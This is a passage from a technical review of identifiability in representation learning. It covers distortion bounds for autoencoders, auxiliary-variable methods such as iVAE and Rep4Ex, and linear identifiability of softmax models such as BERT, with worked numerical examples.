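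The square root makes the bound shrink slowly. To see where it comes from, suppose the codes lie along a thin needle of length 1, and T moves the middle of the needle sideways by 0.1. The distance from each end to the middle grows only from 0.5 to 0.51, but after the best rigid alignment some codes are still 0.05 away from their counterparts. If T moves the middle by 0.01, the change in distance is a hundred times smaller, but the misalignment is only ten times smaller.

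Rounder regions allow less misalignment. If the region is thick enough in every direction, the misalignment is at most proportional to the change in distances, according to another theorem by Väisälä quoted in *Hyers-Ulam stability of isometries on bounded domains* (2021). The constant depends on the region's shape, so this bound helps less if the codes vary much more in some directions than in others.

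### The outputs have to agree, not be correct

Suppose a masked autoencoder has to predict a hidden pixel that is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), given everything visible. The prediction with the lowest squared error is 0.5, which never equals the true value. But every perfectly trained network predicts 0.5, so the first assumption holds. In general, the best prediction under squared error is the average of x given the visible part, and this average is unique. The theorem therefore covers masked autoencoders that can't reconstruct their inputs perfectly.

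However, researchers usually want the codes of complete images, while the loss only involves masked ones. To cover complete images, Nelson and colleagues assume that the network is continuous and that the masked inputs come arbitrarily close to every complete image. The second assumption is doubtful if training always hides a large part of each image.

Imperfect reconstruction is more of a problem when the bottleneck causes it. When eigenvalues tie, for example, two linear autoencoders can have the same error but different outputs, so the theorem doesn't apply. If a plain autoencoder has some remaining error, we therefore need evidence that two runs produce the same outputs. We can check this directly by comparing their reconstructions image by image.

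### Codes in separate clusters

Convexity is a less plausible assumption for data with distinct classes. Suppose D = 2 and the codes fill two discs of radius 1, with the digit 3 centred at (−5, 0) and the digit 7 at (5, 0). A second encoder leaves the codes of the 3s unchanged and rotates those of the 7s by 90 degrees about the centre of their disc. Its decoder reverses this rotation before applying the first decoder. Both autoencoders then give the same outputs, and if the first decoder is an isometry on both discs, so is the second.

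Yet no affine map relates the two sets of codes. Such a map would have to fix every point of the first disc, so it would have to be the identity, but the code (6, 0) becomes (5, 1) under the second encoder. Each cluster is identifiable up to a rigid map, but the clusters' relative position and orientation are not identifiable. With ten clusters, there could be ten different rigid maps. Directions within a cluster would then be comparable between runs, but the direction from one cluster to another would not. Buchholz and Schölkopf note that their theorem, discussed below, does not apply to disconnected regions.

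### The size of the bound

Nelson and colleagues give c₃ ≈ 18.8. To be useful, the bound needs to be well below one latent diameter. For D = 3 it gives:

| L | Largest stretch of a small step | Bound on ε, in latent diameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.27 |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 8.6 |
| 0.37 | 37% | 18 |

The bound falls below one diameter only when L is under about 0.0014. The last row is for a fairly mild three-layer decoder, with orthogonal weight matrices and leaky ReLU units that multiply negative inputs by 0.9. Each layer multiplies distances by at least 0.9, so 1+L is 1/0.9³, or about 1.37.

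A gentler version of the swirl gives a lower limit on the worst case, which helps show how loose the bound of 18 diameters might be. We can build two autoencoders from a decoder that is an isometry on a disc of radius 1 by rotating the codes at radius r by an angle of 0.64 ln r in one and −0.64 ln r in the other. The rotation levels off near the centre to keep it smooth. Both decoders have a constant of about 1.37. The two sets of codes agree at radius 1, but at radius 0.1 one is turned by about 170 degrees relative to the other. After the best rigid alignment, some codes are still 0.34 from their counterparts, a sixth of the diameter. So L = 0.37 allows a substantial disagreement, though one far smaller than 18 diameters.

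For realistic decoders, then, the theorem predicts a direction and not a level: less distortion should mean better agreement between runs.

### The MNIST experiment

Nelson and colleagues tested this prediction by varying the slope α that the leaky ReLU units apply to negative inputs. They trained ten pairs of autoencoders at each of six slopes from 0 to 1. The architecture limits L to 0 at α = 1, 0.37 at 0.9, 7 at 0.5 and 63 at 0.25, and sets no limit at α = 0. They also estimated the distortion in the trained decoders, using ten random directions at each of 1,000 codes. After dropping 11 of the 60 pairs for poor reconstruction, they used the best rigid map to align the codes within each remaining pair.

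As predicted, the average remaining distance fell towards zero as the estimated L did, even though the reconstructions were imperfect. To find out whether separate digit classes had affected the result, they also trained autoencoders on one digit at a time and found a similar pattern.

I think this is weaker support for the theorem than it looks. At α = 1 the units do nothing, so the autoencoder is linear, and linear autoencoders with orthogonal weights agree up to a rotation or reflection anyway if the principal subspace is unique. Raising α reduces the distortion, but it also makes the network more nearly linear, and either change could explain the better agreement. A cleaner test would keep the architecture fixed and vary only a penalty on distortion. The curve that the researchers fitted to the results also had two free parameters, so its fit does not test the size of c_D. (Strictly,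 the theorem doesn't cover these decoders, since leaky ReLU units have a kink at zero.)

### Limiting the average distortion

L is a worst-case measure. A decoder that preserves distances almost everywhere but has one sharp fold gets the same L as a decoder that is badly distorted throughout. Buchholz and Schölkopf use an average instead. If σ₁, …, σ_D are the singular values of the Jacobian of g* at z, one version of their measure Θ is given by

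Θ² = ∫ Σᵢ [(σᵢ − 1)² + (1/σᵢ − 1)²] dz

where the integral runs over the region of possible latent values. Suppose that region has volume 1, and g* stretches one direction by a factor of 3 in a thousandth of it and is an isometry elsewhere. Then L is at least 2, but Θ is only about 0.07.

Their theorem compares the codes with the true latent variables. Among all the models that generate exactly the observed data, choose the one whose map from data to codes is closest to an isometry on average. Its codes then satisfy

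f(x) = A z + b + h(z)

where A is a rotation and the average size of the error h is at most a constant times Θ. (The average is of a high power of ‖h‖, for instance the sixth when D = 3, so large errors still count heavily.) The latent values must fill a bounded, connected region with a reasonably regular boundary, with a density that is neither zero nor infinite anywhere in it.

The proof uses a theorem from the mathematics of elastic materials. If the derivative of a map is close to some rotation at every point, that rotation can't vary much on average from place to place, because neighbouring pieces of the material have to fit together. This limits how much the map can bend overall.

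The error is now proportional to the distortion, without a square root, and one fold no longer ruins the result. But Buchholz and Schölkopf give no value for the constant, so this theorem also predicts only that the error falls as the distortion falls, not how large the error is. It also applies to one specially chosen model rather than to every minimiser of a loss, and they acknowledge that finding it is a difficult optimisation problem.

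They also argue that near-isometry is a safer assumption than a polynomial or piecewise affine form. Polynomials and piecewise affine functions can approximate any continuous injective map, even the swirl, so no data could show that g* is "far from polynomial". Local isometries can't approximate every such map, so g*'s distance from them is meaningful.

To illustrate the difference, they generated data by applying a piecewise linear approximation of a swirl to Gaussian latent variables. This map is identifiable up to an affine map by the theorem of Kivva and colleagues. They then started a variational autoencoder with ReLU units at the correct solution, but training moved it towards a simple rotation or reflection of the data. The bias of training towards maps that preserve distances outweighed the tiny difference in likelihood that the theorem relies on. This bias led to the wrong answer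 here because the true map, a swirl, does not preserve distances.

### Recovering the true latent variables

Theorem 3 of Nelson and colleagues moves from agreement between runs to agreement with the truth. If g* is smooth, injective and locally (1+δ)-bi-Lipschitz, we can put it in place of one of the two decoders in Theorem 1. The map T then goes from the true latent variables to the learned codes, and the same formula bounds its distance from a rigid map, with the larger of L and δ in place of L. (The theorem also assumes independent, non-Gaussian latent variables, but only a later step, which uses ICA to remove the rotation, needs them.)

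The outputs of g* are the data themselves, so the learned outputs agree with them only if the autoencoder reconstructs every data point perfectly. This requirement is much stronger than the one in Theorem 1, and a masked autoencoder that predicts grey for an uncertain pixel doesn't meet it.

For the sliding white square, g* does preserve distances up to a constant factor. Suppose the square is 10 pixels tall, with partly covered pixels shaded in proportion. Moving the square by a tenth of a pixel changes 10 pixels along each vertical edge by 0.1, so the two pictures are 0.1 × √20, or about 0.45, apart. This distance is the same wherever the square starts. Nelson and colleagues prove the corresponding result for idealised images with infinitely many pixels, where they have to blur the edges first.

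With a distance-preserving decoder, the code must therefore be the position itself, up to a shift, a sign and the constant factor. This rules out the code eᶻ from the first section, because the amount by which its decoder stretches a small step changes by a factor of 2.7 as z goes from 0 to 1.

If the square can also change in size, g* is no longer an isometry, because moving a large square changes more pixels than moving a small one. In suitable units, g* still preserves angles. Nelson and colleagues show that the constant for g* is at most √(R/R₀), where R and R₀ are the largest and smallest sizes. If the largest square is twice as wide as the smallest, this gives δ = 0.41, and the bound is again more than one latent diameter.

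For some data, no decoder can make the distortion arbitrarily small. *A Geometric Perspective on Autoencoders* (2023) cites Gauss's theorem that bending a surface without stretching it leaves its intrinsic curvature unchanged. A flat latent space has zero curvature, so a decoder that preserves distances, even up to a constant factor, can only produce surfaces with zero intrinsic curvature. If the data lie on something like a sphere, every decoder has to distort distances, just as every flat map of the Earth does.

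### Training decoders to preserve distances

Several methods add a penalty on distortion to the loss. Gropp, Atzmon and Lipman (2020), in *Isometric Autoencoders*, push the decoder towards an isometry and the encoder towards its pseudo-inverse, which sends each data point to the code of the nearest point on the decoder's surface. Their main concern was that flexible autoencoders have many minimisers that generalise poorly. *Nonlinear Isometric Manifold Learning for Injective Normalizing Flows* (2022) describes how the penalty works: multiply the decoder's Jacobian by a unit vector and penalise any change in the vector's length. *On Geometry Regularization in Autoencoder Reduced-Order Models with Latent Neural ODE Dynamics* (2026) gives a version that checks all directions at once, by averaging

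‖JᵀJ − I‖²

over a batch of codes. This is exact at those codes but needs D derivative computations for each of them.

A third penalty, which *A Geometric Perspective on Autoencoders* attributes to Lee and colleagues, requires only that the decoder stretch distances by the same factor in every direction and at every code. For example, if every singular value is 2, this penalty is zero, while the previous one is 18 for D = 2. Because this penalty doesn't fix the scale, the codes are identifiable at best up to a rigid map and a common scale factor.

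If some autoencoder can reconstruct the data perfectly with an isometric decoder, every minimiser of the penalised loss does so. The exact result then applies, provided the codes fill a connected region. If no such autoencoder exists, minimising the loss balances distortion against reconstruction error. The penalty also averages over codes, so a low value is evidence of a small Θ rather than a small L.

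Nelson and colleagues argue that ordinary training may keep L small without a special penalty. They cite evidence that weight decay, normalisation and residual layers promote "dynamical isometry", the condition that the singular values of a network's Jacobian stay near 1. If every singular value is within 0.1 of 1, L is at most about 0.11. That is good for a trained network, but the bound for D = 3 is still about nine latent diameters.

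They say the main limitation of their work is that the bi-Lipschitz assumption is hard to test. L depends on the code and direction where the decoder distorts distances most, so any sample of codes and directions can only underestimate it. The underestimate can be severe in high dimensions. Suppose D = 512 and the decoder triples the length of steps in one direction but preserves the length of steps perpendicular to it. The true L is 2, but a step in a random direction typically grows by less than 1%. Computing all the singular values at each sampled code would reveal the stretched direction, but could still miss a fold between the sampled codes.

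## Adding information about the latent variables

The swirl goes undetected because a Gaussian cloud looks the same after any rotation about its centre. Suppose the data contain two kinds of cell, each image is labelled with its kind, and the codes of the second kind are centred at (2, 0) instead of the origin. The swirl leaves the first kind's distribution unchanged but smears the second's into a spiral. Because the labels make this change detectable, they rule out the swirl without any restriction on the decoder.

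*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvarinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2019) generalized this idea by adding an observed auxiliary variable u, such as a time index, to each data point. Khemakhem and colleagues then built this approach into an autoencoder.

### The identifiable variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder models each data point as the result of drawing z from a prior, passing it through the decoder g, and adding noise. As in the linear version described earlier, its encoder returns a distribution over codes, and training maximises the ELBO.

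An ordinary variational autoencoder uses the same prior for every data point. In the identifiable version, or iVAE, the prior depends on u, and the encoder receives u along with x. (The Gaussian-mixture prior discussed earlier also has groups, but there nobody observes which group a data point belongs to.) The prior has the form

p(z | u) = Q(z) exp(λ(u)·T(z)) / N(u)

Here T(z) is a list of functions of the latent variables, called the sufficient statistics, and λ(u) is a list of coefficients that depend on u. The factor Q(z) does not depend on u, and N(u) makes the density integrate to 1. For Gaussians with variance 1 and mean m(u), T(z) is z and λ(u) is m(u).

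Suppose two such models give the same distribution of x for every value of u. The proof has four steps:

1. Remove the noise. Adding independent noise multiplies the Fourier transform of a distribution by that of the noise. If the noise distribution is known and its transform is almost never zero, we can divide it out, so the two models also agree on the distribution of noiseless data.
2. Change variables. If the decoders are injective, the encoders f and f′ that invert them satisfy
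log p(f(x) | u) + log J(x) = log p′(f′(x) | u) + log J′(x)
where J(x) and J′(x) are the factors by which f and f′ change volumes near x.
3. Subtract the same equation for a reference value u₀. The volume terms don't depend on u, so they cancel, and so do the factors Q. This leaves
(λ(u) − λ(u₀))·T(f(x)) = (λ′(u) − λ′(u₀))·T′(f′(x)) + constant
4. Write down this equation for as many further values of u as T has entries, and stack the differences λ(u) − λ(u₀) as the rows of a matrix L. Then L T(f(x)) = L′ T′(f′(x)) + b. If L is invertible, T(f(x)) = A T′(f′(x)) + c, with A = L⁻¹L′.

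The matrix A is also invertible. If it weren't, some weighted sum of the entries of T would be constant over all the data, which the theorem's assumptions rule out. The argument for networks that predict through a softmax uses a similar subtraction.

### Three groups in the plane

Let D = 2, and let the groups be Gaussians with unit variance centred at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). Relative to the first group, the log-ratios of the densities are

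2z₁ − 2 and 2z₂ − 2

Because the volume terms cancel, the log-ratios for x equal those for z. If an image is e times as likely in the second group as in the first, its log-ratio is 1, so z₁ = 1.5. If it is 1/e times as likely in the third group as in the first, z₂ = 0.5. We could calculate both z₁ and z₂ from the three data distributions without knowing anything about the decoder.

We did have to know the group centres. A second model might place the last two at (1.41, 1.41) and (−1.41, 1.41). The same image would then have the code (0.71, 1.41), which is the old code rotated by 45 degrees. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues, 2025) proves that any two models can differ only by a rotation or reflection if the variances are fixed at one, the reference group is at the origin and the shifts span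 the latent space. If the variance of each coordinate is not fixed, the models can also differ in the scale of each axis.

With only the first two groups, the single log-ratio is 2z₁ − 2, which doesn't depend on z₂. In two dimensions, the Gaussian prior still determines z₂ up to sign, because the second coordinate must be standard normal given z₁, and the only smooth bijections of a line that preserve a normal distribution with mean zero are the identity and a change of sign. But if we add a third latent variable with mean zero in both groups, we can apply the swirl to (z₂, z₃) without changing either group's distribution. The labels then determine only the z₁ direction, and z₂ and z₃ can still be distorted nonlinearly.

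### How many groups, and how different

The diversity condition requires L to be invertible. Groups at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (4, 0) fail it because all the shifts point in the same direction. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations* (2022) has the same requirement in a different setting. It proves affine recovery when the perturbations of the latent variables span every latent dimension.

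If only the means vary, T has D entries and the proof requires D + 1 groups. If the variances vary too, T contains each zᵢ and each zᵢ², and the proof requires 2D + 1 groups. The ten digit classes of MNIST would therefore support at most nine latent variables in the first case and four in the second. Cutting a long recording into time segments can supply many more values of u, but this helps only if the latent distribution changes between segments.

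An invertible L can still be close to singular. Suppose the groups are at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 0.1). z₂ is then estimated from the log-ratio between the last two groups, where its coefficient is 0.1. An error of 0.05 in that log-ratio shifts the estimate of z₂ by 0.5, or half a standard deviation.

### Linear in the sufficient statistics

The theorem relates T(f(x)) to T′(f′(x)), so it gives linear identifiability of the codes only when T and T′ are both the identity. Suppose the true groups are unit-variance Gaussians but the learner can choose T′ freely. The learner could use the code arcsinh z, with T′ = sinh applied to each coordinate, and a decoder that first applies sinh to the code. The theorem then holds with A equal to the identity, but the codes aren't a linear function of z.

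Richer statistics can also remove the linear mixing. When the latent variables are Gaussians whose means and variances both vary, each new coordinate, such as z′₁, and its square must both be weighted sums of the zᵢ and zᵢ², plus a constant. If z′₁ contained a squared term, its square would have degree 4, which is too high. If z′₁ contained both z₁ and z₂, its square would contain z₁z₂, which neither sum can include. So z′₁ is a single latent variable, rescaled and shifted. When only the means vary, there is no such equation for the square, and the linear mixing remains, as Khemakhem and colleagues acknowledge.

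### Actions that shift the latent variables

Class labels are a blunt kind of side information. An experimenter often knows how much of something she applied, such as the dose of a drug. Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, use such amounts in a method they call Rep4Ex. They assume

z = B a + v and x = g*(z)

where a is the observed action, B is an unknown matrix of rank D, and v is noise that doesn't depend on a. The entries of v may depend on each other, and g* may be any injective map that is differentiable and has bounded slope.

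The average of z at a given action is then an affine function of a. The method requires the learned codes to have the same property:

E[f(x) | a] = W a + α for every a in the training range

Here W and α come from an ordinary linear regression of the codes on the actions. Every affine function of z satisfies this constraint, but z³ does not. If D = 1, B = 1 and v is standard normal, the average code for action a is a³ + 3a, which is not an affine function of a.

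To see why other curved codes fail, let h be the map from z to the code. For each action a, the constraint involves the average of h over noise centred at B a. If this average changes linearly with B a, the average slope of h must be the same wherever the noise is centred. The theorem assumes that the noise has an analytic density whose Fourier transform has no zeros, and that the actions fill some small region instead of taking a few separate values. Under these conditions, the slope itself must be constant, so h is affine.

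Uniform noise shows why the Fourier condition matters. Let v be uniform over an interval of length 1, and let h(z) = z + 0.1 sin(2πz). The sine averages to zero over any interval of length 1, so h satisfies the constraint exactly even though it is nonlinear. With standard normal noise, the constraint rules out this h in theory, but averaging shrinks the sine term by a factor of about 370 million, leaving too little to detect in any realistic sample. In practice, the constraint removes broad bends, and we rely on the network's smoothness to avoid fine ripples.

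A constant encoder also satisfies the constraint, so the codes must still be one-to-one with the data. Saengkyongam and colleagues encourage this by keeping the reconstruction loss and adding λQ(f), where

Q(f) = E[r·r′ k(a, a′)]

Here r = f(x) − W a − α is the residual of one data point, r′ is the residual of another drawn independently, and the kernel k is large when their actions are similar. If residuals at similar actions tend to point in the same direction, the average code departs from the line W a + α and the penalty grows. The penalty works with any kind of autoencoder. λ is set to the largest candidate that raises the reconstruction error by less than 20% over an unpenalised autoencoder.

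The experiment used 1,000 simulated data points with ten observed dimensions, two or four latent variables, and a random neural network as g*. Over 20 repetitions, the R² for predicting z linearly from the codes approached 1 as the effect of the actions increased up to fourfold. A plain autoencoder and a variational autoencoder scored significantly lower. The comparison supports the theorem well, because the plain autoencoder differed only in lacking the penalty.

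### Why an affine code is enough to predict new actions

Suppose the experimenter also records an outcome y, such as a cell's growth, and wants to predict its average at an untested dose. Regressing y on the dose can't determine this average. Saengkyongam and colleagues construct two systems whose average outcomes match over the tested doses but differ beyond them.

The latent variables help because noise gives some training points the latent values that a new action would produce on average. Let z = a + v, where a is the action and v is noise, and suppose the learned code is 3z + 1. Regressing the codes on the actions gives slope 3, intercept 1 and residuals 3v, so the codes for a new action a = 2 follow the distribution of 7 + 3v. The experimenter can then take the function from code to outcome y that she learned from the training data and average it over this distribution. The result equals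 the average outcome over z = 2 + v, since the factor 3 and the shift 1 cancel.

With the code z³, the line fitted to actions spread evenly between −1 and 1 has slope 3.6. At a = 2, it predicts an average code of 7.2, but the true average is 14. Recovering each coordinate up to a nonlinear function therefore isn't enough here, though it is often enough for researchers in nonlinear ICA.

A hidden factor may influence both v and y. The method accounts for this by fitting y as the sum of a function of the code and a function of the residual, so that the second function captures the hidden factor's contribution. *Learning Treatment Representations for Downstream Instrumental Variable Regression* (2025) shows the same cancellation in a fully linear model. It recovers the treatment variables up to an invertible matrix P, and the estimated effects are multiplied by the inverse transpose of P, so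 the predictions don't change.

Saengkyongam and colleagues tested their method in a simulation with 10,000 points, a one-dimensional action and the outcome function −2z + 10 sin z. Its predictions beyond the training range were nearly perfect when the training actions ran from −1.2 to 1.2, and worse for narrower ranges. A neural network that predicted y directly from the action failed outside the training range. With two, four and ten latent variables, they trained on actions between −1 and 1 in each coordinate and tested on actions between −3 and −1. The method's errors were far below the network's and close to those of a version given the true z.

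In practice, sparse data still limit how far one can extrapolate beyond the training actions. In the example z = a + v, with standard normal noise v and training actions between −1 and 1, only about 0.4% of the training points have z above 3. For a = 3, the experimenter has to average over a distribution that has half its mass above 3.

Discrete labels allow a narrower kind of extrapolation. Von Kügelgen and colleagues consider gene knockouts that each add a fixed shift to the latent variables. If the first knockout shifts them by (1, 0) and the second by (0, 1), data from these two and an untreated control identify the latent space, and the model can predict the double knockout, which shifts them by (1, 1). It can't predict an untried third knockout, even one with the same shift as the double knockout, because nothing in the data connects the third knockout's label to its shift.

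### If the side information doesn't act as assumed

Suppose a drug's effect follows the logarithm of the dose a, so that z = log a + v, but the experimenter assumes the effect is proportional to a. The code eᶻ equals a times eᵛ, and its average is proportional to a, so it satisfies the Rep4Ex constraint. Repeated runs could agree on this code even though it is wrong.

If she suspected the problem, she could fix it by using log a as the action. One warning sign is that the residuals of eᶻ spread out as the dose grows, whereas the model assumes noise that doesn't depend on the action. Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest two other checks. One is to hold out a range of actions and see whether predictions are much worse there than on randomly held-out data. The other is to test statistically whether the fitted encoder satisfies the constraint, although the code eᶻ would pass this test.

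The iVAE assumes that the latent variables are independent given u. This can fail when u is age group, for example, because height and weight are still correlated within each group. Such correlation matters less for the linear result, because the log-ratio argument doesn't use independence. If every group has a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance and only the means differ, the log-ratios are still linear in z, and an invertible change of coordinates removes the correlation. The problem is more serious if the shape of the distribution changes with u in a way the model doesn't allow, because the model can then fit the data only by distorting the codes.

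How researchers collect the data can also decide whether the assumptions hold. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) studies methods that compare codes with each other instead of reconstructing data. In its simulations of a robot arm, the codes are linearly identifiable when random motion explores the arm's states evenly, but not when a policy steers the arm towards goals and keeps it in a small part of the latent space. An intervention may also spoil the measurement. In the brain recordings studied in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026), researchers mask the channels closest to the stimulated tissue. The paper proves that one affine map holds across different masks if the channels they share determine the latent state, but notes that the masked channels may contain information the others lack.

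### If training misses the optimum

Khemakhem and colleagues also prove that training an iVAE recovers the true model, up to the stated equivalence, as the amount of data grows. The proof assumes that the encoder's family of distributions contains the true posterior and that the ELBO reaches its maximum. Implementations usually use a Gaussian encoder, but with a nonlinear decoder the true posterior is rarely Gaussian. Training may then produce a model that fits the data slightly worse but has a posterior that is easier to approximate. In that case the learned and true data distributions differ, and the proof, which starts from their being equal, no longer applies. A more flexible encoder reduces the problem, and Rep4Ex avoids it by using a deterministic autoencoder. In simulations that met their assumptions, Khemakhem and colleagues found that the iVAE recovered the latent variables clearly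 better than an ordinary variational autoencoder.

A worse failure is posterior collapse, in which the encoder ignores x and returns the prior for the given u. Kim, Liu and Wei (2022), in *Covariate-informed Representation Learning to Prevent Posterior Collapse of iVAE*, found this on several datasets, including brain images from a study of adolescents. They prove that if the observation noise is large enough, some collapsed solution has a lower loss than a given uncollapsed one, though it can't have a lower loss than the true model when the encoder is flexible enough to match the posterior. To prevent collapse, they mix in a second encoder that doesn't take u as input and so can't reproduce a prior that depends on u.

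*Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* does not contradict this, although it proves that collapse happens exactly when the latent variable is not identifiable. As Kim and colleagues explain, that result concerns whether the data determine z once the parameters are fixed, while the iVAE theorem concerns whether the data determine the parameters.

Two iVAE runs can agree perfectly up to an affine map even when both have collapsed. In the three-group example, each image's average code in a collapsed iVAE is its group's centre. Each run therefore gives only three distinct points, and an affine map can match any three points that aren't on a line to any other three. The codes would contain nothing but the labels. Measuring the agreement within each group would reveal this.

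Even without collapse, practitioners have only finite data. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) criticises the auxiliary-variable theorems on this point, arguing that neither Hyvarinen's framework nor the iVAE specifies how large a sample a practitioner needs.

Real measurements have given mixed results. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) photographed a light source through two rotating polarisers. They controlled five inputs, three colour intensities and two angles, and shifted the mean of one input at a time to create the environments. A contrastive method designed for such shifts received 60,000 images. Its score for matching single codes to single inputs, where 1 is perfect, was 0.285 on the real images and 0.891 on noiseless simulated ones. A supervised network could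 recover the inputs from the real photographs, so the photographs contained the necessary information. Gamella and colleagues attribute the drop to noise, which in this apparatus isn't simply added to a clean image. The drop is large enough to matter, although the score compares individual coordinates and so can't show whether the codes were at least linear mixtures of the inputs.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues trained an autoencoder based on their theorem to predict the effects of combined gene perturbations. In simulations, it made accurate predictions for new combinations where the baselines failed. On real cells, it did better than earlier deep-learning methods but only about as well as a linear version of the same model, so these gene data do not yet justify the nonlinear encoder's extra assumptions.

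## Predicting with a softmax output instead of reconstructing

Masked language models such as BERT also rebuild missing data, but they output probabilities rather than the data. BERT receives a sentence with some tokens (words or pieces of words) blanked out, and for each blank it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Roeder and colleagues liken this task to training a denoising autoencoder. The encoder is still a deep network, but the decoder is only a table with one vector per token. Roeder and colleagues proved that such a decoder can't undo a nonlinear change to the codes, and the term "linear identifiability" for learned representations comes from that proof.

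### The proof by likelihood ratios

Let x be a sentence with a blank, f(x) its code of D numbers, and g(y) the vector for token y. The probability that y fills the blank is a softmax over inner products:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

The sum runs over all candidates y′. GPT-2 has the same form, with y as the next token, and so does an ordinary classifier, with y as the class.

Suppose a second model (f′, g′) with the same D gives the same probabilities for every x and y.

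1. Divide the probability of y by that of a reference candidate y₀. The denominators cancel, and taking logarithms gives
(g(y) − g(y₀))·f(x) = (g′(y) − g′(y₀))·f′(x)
2. Write down this equation for D different candidates. Let the differences g(yᵢ) − g(y₀) be the columns of a matrix L, and define L′ in the same way. Then Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x).
3. If L and L′ are both invertible, f′(x) = A f(x) with A = (L L′⁻¹)ᵀ, which is also invertible.

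(The preprint by Roeder and colleagues drops the transpose in its last line, although the line before has it.)

The diversity condition is that we can choose candidates that make L and L′ invertible. The candidates must be the same for every x, because otherwise A could change from one input to the next. BERT meets this requirement because it scores the same vocabulary for every blank. Contrastive methods need more care because the model picks the right answer from a small set that varies with the input.

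If the output layer also adds an offset to each candidate's score, the equation in step 2 gains a constant, and the codes agree up to an affine map.

Roeder and colleagues make a similar claim for the output vectors, g′(y) = B g(y), but this leaves out a shift. Adding the same vector v to every g(y) multiplies every term of the softmax by exp(f(x)·v), which cancels. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove a version that includes the shift. Comparisons of token vectors between models should therefore use the differences between token vectors within each model.

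### Three candidates, then two

Let D = 2, and suppose only "cat", "dog" and "car" can fill the blank. The first model gives them the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The coordinates of f(x) are then the log probability ratios of "dog" to "cat" and of "car" to "cat". If a sentence gives the three words probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, its code is (ln 2, ln 3), or about (0.69, 1.10).

The second model uses the vectors (0, 0), (1, −1) and (0, 1). L is the identity, L′ has the columns (1, −1) and (0, 1), and A is the matrix from the running example, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The new code is (1.79, 1.10), so the score of "dog" is 1.79 − 1.10 = 0.69, as before. Without the transpose, the code would be (0.69, 1.79), which would make "dog" a third as likely as "cat" instead of twice as likely.

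Now remove "car". Only the first coordinate affects the probabilities, so the second model could use the code

f′(x) = (f₁(x), s(x))

with any function s. The second direction is free. It could contain f₂ + |f₁|, for example, or it could be zero for every sentence. An autoencoder that needed f₂ to rebuild its input couldn't discard it like this.

K candidates determine at most K − 1 directions. A standard ResNet-50 has 2,048 features before its 1,000 ImageNet classes, which leaves at least 1,049 directions free. This limit is less of a problem for language models. The smallest GPT-2, for example, has 768 code dimensions and about 50,000 tokens. Roeder and colleagues add that randomly initialised output vectors have linearly dependent differences with probability zero. An exactly singular L is therefore unlikely, but a trained model could still have a nearly singular one.

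When the diversity condition holds, step 2 also implies that the code is an invertible linear function of D log-ratios. Two sentences that lead to the same predictions for the blank therefore have the same code, however much they differ in meaning.

The theorem covers only the layer just before the softmax. Later layers can undo a nonlinear change to an earlier layer's representation, as an autoencoder's decoder can. Ruling this out requires something like the distortion limit discussed earlier.

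It also requires the two models' predictions to be exactly equal. Minimising the cross-entropy loss ensures this if both models can represent the true distribution. Marconato and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that they can. A model with a fixed D can represent only some distributions, and a softmax gives every token a positive probability, although many sequences of tokens never occur in real text.

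### Codes of different dimension, and shared linear properties

Marconato and colleagues remove both the diversity condition and the requirement of equal D. They start from the fact that the predictions depend only on the products f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)). Any part of a code that is perpendicular to all the output differences has no effect on the predictions, and neither does any part of an output difference that is perpendicular to all the codes. The number of dimensions left after discarding these parts is the model's effective complexity.

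We can also compute the effective complexity from the predictions. It is the rank of the table with a row for every input x, a column for every candidate y, and the log-ratio log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) in each cell. Two models with equal predictions therefore have the same effective complexity, even if one has 768 code coordinates and the other has 1,600.

Under the theorem, two models with the same vocabulary make equal predictions exactly when invertible linear maps, compatible with the inner product, relate their remaining parts. In the example with only "cat" and "dog", the effective complexity is 1, so the theorem guarantees a linear relation along only one of the two directions.

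The same paper asks which linear properties carry over from one model to another. Suppose that appending the question q, "Is the text written in English?", changes the code of any text s by a fixed affine map:

f(s + q) = M f(s) + m

A linear probe on f(s) can then predict how the model would divide its probability between "yes" and "no". If a second model makes the same predictions and the diversity condition holds, f′ = A f, and substitution gives

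f′(s + q) = A M A⁻¹ f′(s) + A m

So the second model has the property too. Without diversity, this requires the property to involve only the parts of the codes that affect predictions. Then either all models with a given distribution have the property or none do, hence the paper's title.

The difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest", within the part that affects predictions, if and only if the log-ratios of the two pairs' probabilities are proportional in every context. This is a demanding condition. In a text about lotteries, for example, the odds of "luckiest" against "lucky" would have to determine the odds of "easiest" against "easy". Real models can satisfy the condition only approximately, and the theorem doesn't cover approximate properties. It also doesn't explain why text should produce linear properties.

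### Nearly equal predictions can hide very different codes

Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models' codes need not be nearly linearly related even when their predictions are nearly equal, if the difference between predictions is measured by the KL divergence averaged over inputs.

A small case of their construction has D = 2 and four classes. Suppose every image of a class has the same code:

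| Class | Code in model 1 | Code in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Dog | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Car | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Ship | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |

In each model, the output vector of a class is ρ times its code. The models differ only in that cars and ships have swapped places.

No affine map relates the two sets of codes, because an affine map sends midpoints to midpoints. In model 1, the midpoint between cat and car and the midpoint between dog and ship are both the origin, but in model 2 they are (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5).

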